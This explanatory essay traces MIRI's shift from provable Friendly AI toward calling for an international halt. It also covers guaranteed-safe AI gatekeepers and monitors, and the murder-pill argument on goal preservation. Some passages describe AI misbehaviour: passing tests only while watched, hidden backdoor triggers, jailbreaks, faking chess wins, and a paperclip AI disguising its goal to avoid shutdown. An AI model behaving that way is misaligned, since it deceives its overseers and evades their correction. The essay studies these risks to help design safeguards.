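### After deep learning

Deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing out the rules, went on to produce the leading AI systems. This settled much of the argument about what kind of machine to expect. The programmers of these networks do not write down a utility function that a proof could refer to. Sotala and his co-author were right that messy methods would succeed first, although their main example, OpenCog, did not. The outcome also strongly supports Sinick and Dewey. Dewey still gave MIRI's research some chance of success, in large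 part because advanced AI might look unlike the systems of 2017.

Karnofsky's record is mixed. Many of the new systems began as tools that answered questions, as he had predicted. But developers soon turned them into agents, with little extra work, by connecting the same networks to software that carries out the networks' suggestions. He had also hoped that people could clearly see a tool's reasoning, but a neural network's inner calculations are very hard to read. He had acknowledged that some AGI designs might be too opaque to run as tools, but added that most of those designs would rule out Friendliness theory too.

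Researchers haven't learned from deep learning whether a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous, or whether an aligned AI would build aligned successors. Training on human demonstrations and feedback has become standard practice, in line with the approach Dewey preferred. He was unsure whether this approach would still work for an AI much more powerful than a human, and its success so far doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

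## Why its own proponents stopped expecting it to work

By 2024 MIRI no longer expected anyone's research to make advanced AI safe in time, and its main aim was to persuade governments to halt the technology. It had given up three things along the way, which people often run together:

- proof as the standard for a safe AI, which had faded from its plans by 2018;
- foundational theory as the main route to a safe AI, which its leaders stopped relying on in late 2020;
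- the hope that any technical solution would arrive in time, which Yudkowsky had mostly lost by 2021 and MIRI as an organization by the end of 2023.

Someone can give up one of these and keep the others. In 2018, for example, Soares was not asking for a proof of safety but still thought it very possible that basic research would be ready before AGI.

### Mathematics first

In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and prioritize mathematical research on Friendly AI. It separated the open problems that were already stated precisely enough to count as mathematics from those that were still philosophy, such as how to extrapolate human values. It hoped the philosophy problems would become mathematics problems over time, as questions about information did after Claude Shannon's work in 1948.

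MIRI started with mathematics for largely practical reasons. Good philosophical work was hard to buy, and a mathematician could take up a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. When MIRI posted one draft, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. These reasons were sensible, but they led MIRI to work on problems such as goal stability, which Yudkowsky had called relatively straightforward in 2004, and to put off choosing the goal, which he had thought harder.

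Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 conversation gives a good idea of the role MIRI expected proof to play. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were talking to Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky wanted a theorem prover and distrusted every statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said he trusted such guarantees within their limits. But a superintelligent AI would face situations unlike those in its tests, and he didn't believe testing could give even 90% confidence in it.

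He wanted rigour mainly where the system modifies itself or decides what to do. He was happy to include a vision module trained by well-understood statistical methods, since it would only supply beliefs. Muehlhauser compared the effort to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test some parts statistically and add spare hardware.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both insisted that an AI had to be designed for safety from the ground up. Yudkowsky thought developers could take useful parts from a big, conglomerated AI system but probably couldn't fit a Friendly architecture on top of it. Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". So they had already described a situation in which their approach would be of little use, and they considered it likely unless someone made a special effort.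 They hoped a careful project would build AGI first.

The following year MIRI (2014) reported more confidence in this course and planned to invest more in technical research.

### The research begun in 2017

According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI had been interested since 2015 in running several research programmes at once. In 2017 it started new ones that needed engineers as well as mathematicians. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) outlined these new programmes but kept the technical details private.

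The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly measuring its error on training data and slightly adjusting each of its internal numbers to reduce that error. Soares thought an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice. MIRI wanted an alternative that was just as widely applicable but designed from the start for people to understand.

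Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of wondering as a child how infinity plus 8 could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, from the late 19th century, cleared up such puzzles. Pairing 1 with 9, 2 with 10, 3 with 11 and so on shows that removing the first eight whole numbers leaves a set of the same size. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Soares believed that people were still as confused about words like "optimization" as they had been about infinity before Cantor.

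This is a much looser standard than proof. Soares admitted that one had to judge progress mostly by abstract argument, with few working demonstrations. His target was also more modest than the Friendly AI of 2004. In a footnote, he wrote that he hoped to learn how to align AI systems that perform limited tasks, not to learn everything needed for an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes.

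Soares still listed the older theory as a major focus for MIRI. He said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, the question of how an agent can approve successors that share its goals, and that a paper would follow soon, or at least eventually.

In December 2020 MIRI (2020) reported "limited progress" on the directions begun in 2017. Soares wrote that the project to find new foundations had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether it failed because of how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Lack of money was probably not the problem, since MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million that year and had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

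This update scaled back only MIRI's newer research directions, according to a MIRI employee replying to a LessWrong reader who thought MIRI was giving up its approach to the theory of agents. MIRI's newsletter summary of the update also refers to the research described in 2018. MIRI kept supporting mathematical work on agents, including a new way to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered, so the update was not a clear admission that the attempt to prove goal stability had failed.

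The proof-based work had already lost its central place in 2017, when MIRI's leaders became more excited about a newer project, so the 2020 statement is not evidence that the proof-based work had failed. But that newer project was also an attempt to put AI on new foundations, and after it failed, the leaders had no foundational programme they were willing to rely on.

### From no plan to an international halt

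In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from an invited group in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript that November. Asked how he would reassign the alignment researchers if he were in charge, he said he didn't know, because the situation looked "incredibly grim" and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He also wasn't sure what to try in alignment himself.

He blamed technical difficulty more than a lack of cooperation. Even if a few careful projects built AGI first and agreed not to race each other, he expected another group to build its own between three months and two years later. The careful projects could stop it only with a very powerful AI of their own, and he thought they couldn't align one in the time they had. He was sceptical of campaigns to make the public fear AI research. They might cause a delay of three months or two years, but he asked what the delay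 would be for "if we all die at the end".

The following year he set out his reasons in "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 points. He wrote that he would settle for a powerful AI that carries out one hugely useful engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He was not asking for "provable" alignment, or for certainty that an AI won't kill everyone, and he thought people were not on course to achieve even this much. But he denied that the problem was impossible. He wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

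Later, a MIRI employee wrote on LessWrong that MIRI had no organizational plan for solving alignment. The employee said MIRI was trying to get funding for any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" and would put everything into a better idea if one appeared.

In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, published a strategy that put policy first, public communication second and research third. The policy goal was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand it far better. Bourgon said the change came about because MIRI had even less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Bourgon still thought policy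 was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than the alternatives.

One MIRI staff member disagreed in a footnote to the strategy, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that regulators needed technical work on safety standards.

Soares and Yudkowsky wanted a halt partly so that smarter people could do the research later. They thought that people at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all, and that humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, for instance by running human minds on computers. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international ban.

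### Why they lost hope

One reason is that companies went on to build neural networks. The proof that Yudkowsky described in 2010 was about an AI that tries to maximize a goal function U, so something in the machine has to correspond to U. A neural network's developers write a formula, called the loss function, that scores its errors during training. But that formula is part of the training process, and the finished network may pursue something else.

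Suppose developers train a network to walk to the exit of a maze, and the exit is always green. A network that heads for exits and one that heads for green things get the same score on every training maze. They behave differently only when the exit is red, and nobody can tell from the loss function which network the training produced. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky argues that even intense training on an exact loss function does not create an AI that pursues it. His evidence is human evolution, in which natural selection rewarded our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. He adds that nobody has a general way to put a particular goal into a network, or to check that it is there.

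If he is right, the designers can't state the theorem, let alone prove it, because they don't know what to write in place of U. A proof might still be possible for a machine built in another way, but MIRI had spent about three years looking for another way and had found none that it still believed in.

Another reason was slow progress on the theory. Soares wrote in 2020 that when a field has a deadline, it is better to abandon work that moves too slowly. MIRI had also failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. Even Soares could not say why the 2017 project had failed, and a few years' work by a small group is only weak evidence that such problems are very hard, though it is better evidence that the group would not solve them soon.

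The slowness mattered more if AGI was likely to arrive soon. In 2021, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. When most of MIRI's researchers were polled in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years. Some of them had been more impressed than they expected by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. MIRI had by then spent more than nine years on the mathematics of Friendly AI since making it the priority, so a researcher who accepted the median forecast had good reason to doubt that the same approach would finish in time. AI has continued to advance quickly, and this reason has held up well.

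These points make a strong case for not waiting for a proof, but a weaker case that no technical method can work. That second claim also requires that training, testing and studying neural networks can't align them, which many alignment researchers did not accept. In the LessWrong comments on the 2021 transcript, one of these researchers complained that Yudkowsky dismissed everyone else's work on neural networks even though MIRI's own choices of research had achieved little, and later apologized for the tone. Another commenter compared MIRI's leaders to a man who concludes from his genes that exercise can't help him and never tries a month at the gym.

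Others defended the pessimism. One compared the problem to building a bridge to the moon, where the people who understand it best will be the gloomiest and stronger metal won't help. Which comparison fits depends on whether improving the usual methods can overcome the remaining difficulties. MIRI's record can't settle that, because its researchers had mostly worked on something other than trained networks, and their failures are weak evidence of how far the usual methods can go.

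### What MIRI had promised

People also disagree about what MIRI's original plan was, and so about what it gave up. In 2025 Wei Dai, whose doubts about proofs Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, wrote on LessWrong that MIRI's plan around 2013 was to build a world-altering Friendly AI. He considered this a bad plan even given what people knew at the time, because a small team in a hurry would be likely to miss subtle safety problems. Participants in the discussion that followed disagreed about whether it had been a serious plan at all.

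One of them accepted that around 2004, give or take three years, there had been a plan to build a "sovereign" AI, which acts on its own judgement of what is good for humanity. He recalled that by the time he entered the field, he was thinking of an AI that performs a limited task, and used the sovereign mainly for thought experiments. He didn't know when Yudkowsky and others had changed their minds.

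Building a Friendly AI was a real aim in 2013, though MIRI did not insist on being the builder. In the transcript from that year, Yudkowsky said that civilization wasn't handling the problem of Friendly AI, "so our mission: just go do it". He had little hope of handing a set of results to another group that was about to finish an AGI, but he added that the work didn't have to happen in MIRI's basement, as long as the project that did it had been careful from the beginning. By 2018 Soares was writing about limited tasks, and in "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky called the sovereign far out of reach for a first attempt.

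In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of techniques that guarantee an AI's values through a billion changes, and a reader could fairly take that as a promise of something close to proof. By 2013, however, he and Muehlhauser were asking for rigour mainly in certain parts of an AI. The standard had narrowed before MIRI stopped organizing its work around it, so it is not quite accurate to say that MIRI promised a proof that a finished AI would be safe.

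Dai's argument also bears on what MIRI's leaders say now. One participant in the thread argued that Yudkowsky is often seriously wrong or overconfident, and that if the sovereign was a mistake, his later plan for a limited AI may have been one too. The reply was that this argument proves too much. Many amateurs wrongly believe their own ciphers are secure, but an expert can still have good reason to trust a particular system, given certain mathematical assumptions and a certain class of attacks. However, cryptographers earned that trust over decades, as people attacked their systems and published the flaws, and nobody has yet been able to test a plan for superhuman AI this way.

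## The case for guaranteed-safe AI

As MIRI was losing hope in a technical solution, other researchers revived proof in a different form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name guaranteed-safe AI to a family of proposals in which developers must show that an AI's chance of causing a specified harm stays below a stated limit. Its 17 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They wanted guarantees about an AI's effects in the world, which Yudkowsky's proof deliberately left out. Such a guarantee doesn't require anyone to find a goal inside a neural network, because it concerns the effects of the network's outputs.

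### Why tests are not enough

Developers usually test an AI by giving it standard questions and by asking skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can reveal a fault, but passing them is weak evidence against faults that nobody triggered. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could even give a network a hidden trigger that is about as hard to detect as a good cipher is to break.

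Tests also have to resemble the conditions the AI will meet later, and the AI's own presence can change those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that once human drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may become more aggressive around them. A capable AI might also recognize a test and behave well only until it ends. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve either problem.

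Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants expect more than a good test record. They also expect a figure for how often a serious accident will happen, along with the assumptions behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to better engineering theory. This example supports theory and measured risk more than formal proof, since engineers made bridges safe without machine-checked proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, also compares quantitative limits on AI risk with the standards for jet engines and reactors. It adds that current methods can't give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems.

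### The three components

Electricity grids are a useful example because their operators need reliability and could gain a lot from AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* says today's automatic controls follow fixed rules, such as switching on backup power when the voltage drops. An AI could consider weather, demand and batteries together. But according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, an Oxford project on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, a lack of safety guarantees is keeping the industry from adopting one promising AI method.

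A guaranteed-safe controller for the grid would need three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how demand, wind and equipment faults may change and how the grid responds to each command;
- a *safety specification*, which says what effects are acceptable, for example that the probability of a blackout in a year is at most 0.1%;
- a *verifier*, which establishes whether the controller meets the specification if the world model is right.

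The 0.1% limit and the other grid figures below are illustrative. Observation alone could hardly confirm that a controller meets this limit, since 95% confidence would require about 3,000 years of operation without a blackout. A simulator could cover that period quickly, but it is itself a world model.

Let π be the controller and m the world model. The specification ψ assigns the pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, here the probability of a year without a blackout. The verifier calculates a range that contains this number, and the controller passes if the whole range lies between 0.999 and 1.

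Where people are hard to predict, the world model can list what they might do without assigning probabilities. For example, it might specify that demand can rise by any amount up to 2 gigawatts in an hour, and the proof then has to hold for every amount in that range.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely. An AI that only has to keep blackouts below 0.1% can stop once it has done so, whereas one told to make them as rare as possible always has a reason to do more, perhaps by taking control of people's appliances.

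They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
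| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using internal states too |
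| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every case in unlimited time |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

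Each column is a separate scale, so levels can't be compared across columns. World-model level 5 suits a claim such as "the controller never sends a command above a fixed limit", which can be true whatever happens outside the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The grid example uses level 3 for the world model and the specification, and level 9 for the verifier.

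### Why the AI that finds the proof need not be trusted

A *proof certificate* is information that lets a simple program confirm an answer without repeating the work of finding it. Suppose an AI claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding a factor takes searching, but if the AI supplies the certificate 83 × 97, anyone can check the claim by multiplying. It doesn't matter whether the AI is honest, because false factors would give the wrong product.

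Formal proofs are easy to check. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite a 300-line program that checks proofs in one formal language, in time proportional to the proof's length. They would let an AI write a program and its proof, but never the checker.

An AI can shorten the search for a proof by splitting the problem into parts. If a proof is a string of 40 zeros and ones, there are about a trillion candidates. If the AI can find each half separately, there are only about 2 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at this, as it did at searching through moves in chess and Go.

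For the grid, the certificate could be a formula that gives each state of the grid a risk score. The AI has to prove three things about the score:

- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in any state with a blackout.
- It starts at 0.0001, and under the proposed controller its expected value rises by at most 0.0000001 an hour, whatever the world model allows to happen.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected score at the end is at most 0.0001 + 8,760 × 0.0000001 = 0.000976. If we stop updating the score at the first blackout, every possible year with a blackout ends with a score of at least 1, so the probability of a blackout is at most 0.0976%, just under the limit. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier argument that an AI's goals survive if their expected score never falls.

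The hard part is inventing the formula. The checker only has to confirm a proof that the three conditions hold, and that proof can cover whole ranges of states at once. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan of May 2026, Ammann suggests training a neural network to act as the formula when nobody can write one by hand.

### A gatekeeper, step by step

A *gatekeeper* is a safeguard that lets an AI act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier version of the same plan, lists electricity grids among its possible first uses. For the grid controller, the process would go like this:

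1. Grid engineers write the world model and the specification with help from AI, and people audit both.
2. An AI that nobody has to trust trains a controller and looks for a certificate that the controller meets the 0.1% limit.
3. A small checker, which has its own proof of correctness, examines the certificate. If it finds an invalid step, the controller stays disconnected and the AI tries again. If the certificate is valid, the controller goes into service.
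4. A monitor compares measurements from the grid with the world model. If demand rises by 2.5 gigawatts in an hour, when the model allows only 2, the certificate no longer applies.
5. A simpler backup controller takes over. Its proof allows for rises of up to 5 gigawatts, and it copes by keeping more power stations running, at greater cost.

The grid still needs a controller after the AI is shut down, so a backup must take over. The backup must be able to steady the grid from any state in which it might take control, and the monitor must act early enough for the backup to succeed. Operators can also approve a controller for a month at a time and verify it again before each renewal. A shorter period is easier to verify because the proof has less of the future to cover.

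The checker removes the need to trust the AI about blackouts, but not about everything else. A controller that prevented blackouts by ruining the batteries would pass if the specification didn't mention batteries. People also have to trust the world model, the checker and the hardware. This is still a big improvement on trusting a large neural network, because experts can examine a specification and a 300-line program.

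Dalrymple and colleagues note that mistakes in the world model can add up over time, as the risks from repeated self-modification do. Suppose the grid model has a one-in-10-million chance of being wrong in any hour. Over a year, this adds almost 0.09 percentage points to the 0.0976% risk that the certificate allows, nearly doubling it to about 0.19%. The engineers would need a stricter certificate, or a monitor that catches most of the errors in time. They would also have to estimate the model's error rate, which no proof can supply.

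Critics doubt that anyone can model complicated surroundings well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where regulators can challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, its world must be predictable enough to model. This second answer is weaker, because an AI might predict the world well using a model that no human could audit.

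Proponents also see political and economic advantages. Countries or companies that distrust each other could run the same checker on the same certificate, much as nuclear treaties have relied on each side's ability to verify the other's actions. Developers have to repeat tests for each new AI, but they could reuse specifications and proof tools, so the cost of verification might fall over time.

### Differences within the family

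The proposals differ in what they would deploy and in how strong a guarantee they require. Tegmark and Omohundro want the strongest guarantee. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about their work, Tegmark (2023) said he wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, which is much stricter than limiting its probability.

They consider the inside of a neural network too messy to verify, so in their plan the AI systems in use would generally be ordinary programs. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as a program with a proof attached. Secure hardware would refuse to run any program without a valid proof. If terrorists tried to make and spread a virus, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before working.

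Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they argue, a system with no proof of safety must have a flaw, and a powerful AI may find it. But a safe system may have a proof that nobody has found, and attackers may never find the flaw in an unsafe one. The argument is therefore a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every system without a known proof will fail. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious and want developers to use proofs alongside tests and other methods.

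Recent results support part of the plan. In a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI could write programs with valid proofs in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust, a general programming language, and 27% in Lean, a language for writing proofs. These results show progress in writing verified code, but not that people can turn everything a large network has learned into such code. Tegmark and Omohundro had earlier admitted that an AI might need to reach AGI level before it could rewrite its own knowledge this way, which could be too late. Tegmark now conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent.

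Dalrymple's plan would still use neural networks, but train them to be easier to verify. He wants a limit on the probability of harm in a particular use, such as running a power grid. He also accepts some weaker evidence, including estimates that are guaranteed to become exact only with unlimited computing time. ARIA, the British government agency that funds the plan, has since moved money from training specialized AI to building general tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. By May 2026, Ammann, who had become the programme's director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely".

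Bengio's approach is to estimate the danger of each action just before an AI takes it. Bengio and Cohen (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with a set of theories that could explain the evidence so far. Each theory makes its own prediction of how likely an action is to cause harm. Suppose the grid controller wants to switch off a power line for repairs, and three theories are possible:

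| Theory | Chance that it is right | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The other lines can carry the load | 90% | 0.01% |
| The other lines may overheat | 9% | 0.1% |
| Another line has hidden damage | 1% | 20% |

The average prediction, weighted by how likely each theory is, is about 0.22%. This is a reasonable estimate, but the true risk could be much higher. If one of the three theories is right, the risk can't exceed the highest prediction, 20%. Relying on that figure would block the repair, and with a long enough list of theories, the same approach would block almost every action. Ignoring the hidden-damage theory lowers the limit to 0.1%, but leaves a 1% chance that the limit is wrong. Bengio and Cohen accept this kind of tradeoff between a tighter limit and certainty that it holds. More evidence improves the choice. For example, an inspection that finds no damage would make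 the 20% theory much less likely.

With a realistic number of theories, an exact calculation usually takes too much computing power, so a neural network would have to approximate it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. It could judge another AI's proposed actions, and it would have no goal that a false answer could serve. Its developers would still need separate evidence that training had produced a system without goals, because a limit on the risk of each action is reliable only if the system calculating it is.

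## Do rational agents keep their goals? The murder-pill argument

Yudkowsky's plan needed an AI that would try to keep its own goals. In his 2006 chapter, he argued that a rational agent would do this, just as he would refuse to knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, "because currently I prefer that my fellow humans not die". The pill might make him very happy, but he has to decide before taking it, while he still cares about the people he would kill.

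The argument doesn't require the goals to be good. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky discusses old magazine covers on which an insect-like alien carries off a woman. An alien that likes hard exoskeletons would have no reason to re-engineer itself to like soft skin, even if it were advanced enough to do so. An illustrator therefore couldn't defend the covers just by saying that advanced aliens have this ability.

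### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent predicts the outcome of each action and scores it by the goals it has now.
2. It correctly predicts that after taking the pill it would pursue different goals.
3. By its present goals, the resulting outcome is worse.
4. The pill brings no other benefit that makes up for this.

It follows that the agent refuses the pill.

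Suppose an agent's utility function scores each murder −1 and ignores everything else. The murder pill would change the function so that each murder scores +1. The agent expects to commit 10 murders if it takes the pill and none if it doesn't.

| How the agent scores the future | Refuse the pill | Take the pill | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present utility function | 0 | −10 | Refuse |
| By the utility function it will have then | 0 | +10 | Take |

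The agent makes the same predictions in both rows, but its choice reverses. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only for an agent that scores the future by its present goals.

Steve Omohundro, who later wrote about provably safe systems with Tegmark, extended the argument to AI in general. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In a 2008 conference talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it had wanted.

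He allowed three exceptions:

- The utility function may refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by changing the stored function.
- Storing the utility function may be expensive, so the agent may delete parts that it never expects to use.
- A change of goals may help in a conflict. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman, who pointed out that an agent could deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting them see it.

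Omohundro thought the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting.

The claim about AI in general also depends on whether most goals give an agent reason to keep them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires, and found that rational choice still creates a bias towards keeping those desires. This supports Omohundro, although a bias is weaker than a drive that appears in almost every system.

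### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. At every step in the paper's model, an agent acts on the world and chooses either the utility function or the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time, so the model exaggerates what a real machine could do.

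Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the top score of 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
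- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function and takes into account how its changed self would act.

For example, suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a score of 1 at every step adds up to 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Suppose also that the agent averages 0.5 per step when it tries to win. After the change, it would average 0.1 because it would have no reason to try.

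| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Change |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that begins with an optimal policy makes only changes that are harmless according to its original utility function.

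The proof for realistic agents goes one step at a time. If the agent chose a successor that would act worse in some situation that might arise, its expected score would fall. It therefore chooses a successor that acts optimally by the original function. That successor faces the same choice, as does every later one. The agent may still rewrite itself in other ways, for example to run faster. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, while this theorem covers every optimal policy.

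Realistic agents score well because they maximize the quantity used to measure their performance, a result Everitt and colleagues admit is "nearly tautological." The results about the other two kinds are more informative, because both are easy to build by mistake. A designer who assumes that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent.

Under the theorem, the chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might still cheat by tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. Omohundro's remedy was to define utility by what should happen in the world. A chess robot that wants to win games has no reason to increase its win counter directly, unlike one that just wants a high number in the counter.

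### When a change of goals pays

Someone might also pay an agent to change its goals. In a well-known variation on the murder-pill argument, someone offers Gandhi money to take a pill that weakens his objection to murder by 1%. He could do a lot of good with the money, and a man with 99% of Gandhi's scruples is still very unlikely to kill anyone. But he then gets the same offer again and considers it with slightly weaker scruples.

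Suppose there are 100 pills, and the payment for each saves one life. At first Gandhi considers committing one murder as bad as letting 100 people die, and each pill lowers this number by 1. When the number is w, the next pill adds 1/(2w) to the number of murders he can expect to commit. The first pill adds 0.005 murders, the 51st adds 0.01 and the last adds 0.5.

Gandhi evaluates each pill by the scruples he has at the time, so he always calculates its harm as w × 1/(2w), or half a life, while the payment saves a whole life. If he judges each pill separately, he takes all 100. He saves 100 lives but can expect to commit about 2.6 murders, which the original Gandhi would consider as bad as 259 deaths. The original Gandhi would have preferred to stop after 50 pills, saving 50 lives with an expected harm he would consider as bad as about 34 deaths.

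Gandhi's mistake is to ignore how each pill affects his later decisions. If he foresees that he will accept every offer once he starts, he should refuse the first. If a friend can reliably keep the second 50 pills from him, he should take the first 50. He would then knowingly give up half his scruples because doing so serves his original goals.

The desire for revenge works in a similar way. Suppose a thief can take $10 from an agent, and punishing the thief would cost the agent another $15. An agent that cares only about money won't punish the thief, and the thief knows this. If the agent gives itself a strong desire for revenge and the thief can see it, the thief stays away and the agent keeps its $10. Threats can also give an agent a reason to change its goals. An AI that wants only paperclips, and expects people to switch it off when they find out, might make more paperclips by adopting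 a goal that people will tolerate.

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover these cases, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations depend on its actions in the world and not on changes to its policy or utility function. This rules out anyone rewarding the agent for adopting new goals. Without that assumption, an agent with a goal such as "fewer murders" protects the goal only while having it is the best way to reduce murders.

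### Agents without one fixed goal

The murder-pill argument also assumes that the agent has definite goals to judge the pill by. Omohundro argued that an AI without a coherent utility function would give itself one. He described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays $1 for each move to a city it prefers, three moves bring it back to where it started with $3 less. Market competition and natural selection penalize only the weaknesses they expose, but he expected a self-improving AI to look for all of its own weaknesses and remove them, if this didn't take too many resources.

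Even if he is right, the argument gives reason to expect stable goals only after the agent has repaired its preferences. The agent can break the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Each reversal gives a different ranking of the cities, and the circular preferences can't determine which ranking to choose. If the options were ways of treating people, the choice could matter a great deal. The agent might also avoid the loss while keeping its circular preferences, by remembering its earlier trades and refusing the one that completes the circle.

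An AI may also have different goals at different times. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue, distinguishes systems that pursue one goal in every context from systems that capably pursue different goals in different contexts. An assistant of the second type might translate a letter for one user and repair a program for another. Its goal while translating gives it no obvious reason to protect the goals it has while programming. However, if its goal in one context is strong enough, it might make that goal permanent and so remove the others.

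In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty for instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom's thesis that certain means are useful for almost any final goal. Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main accounts he examines supports it. This matters less for an agent with a utility function, which can compare actions by expected utility, than for claims about all intelligent agents.

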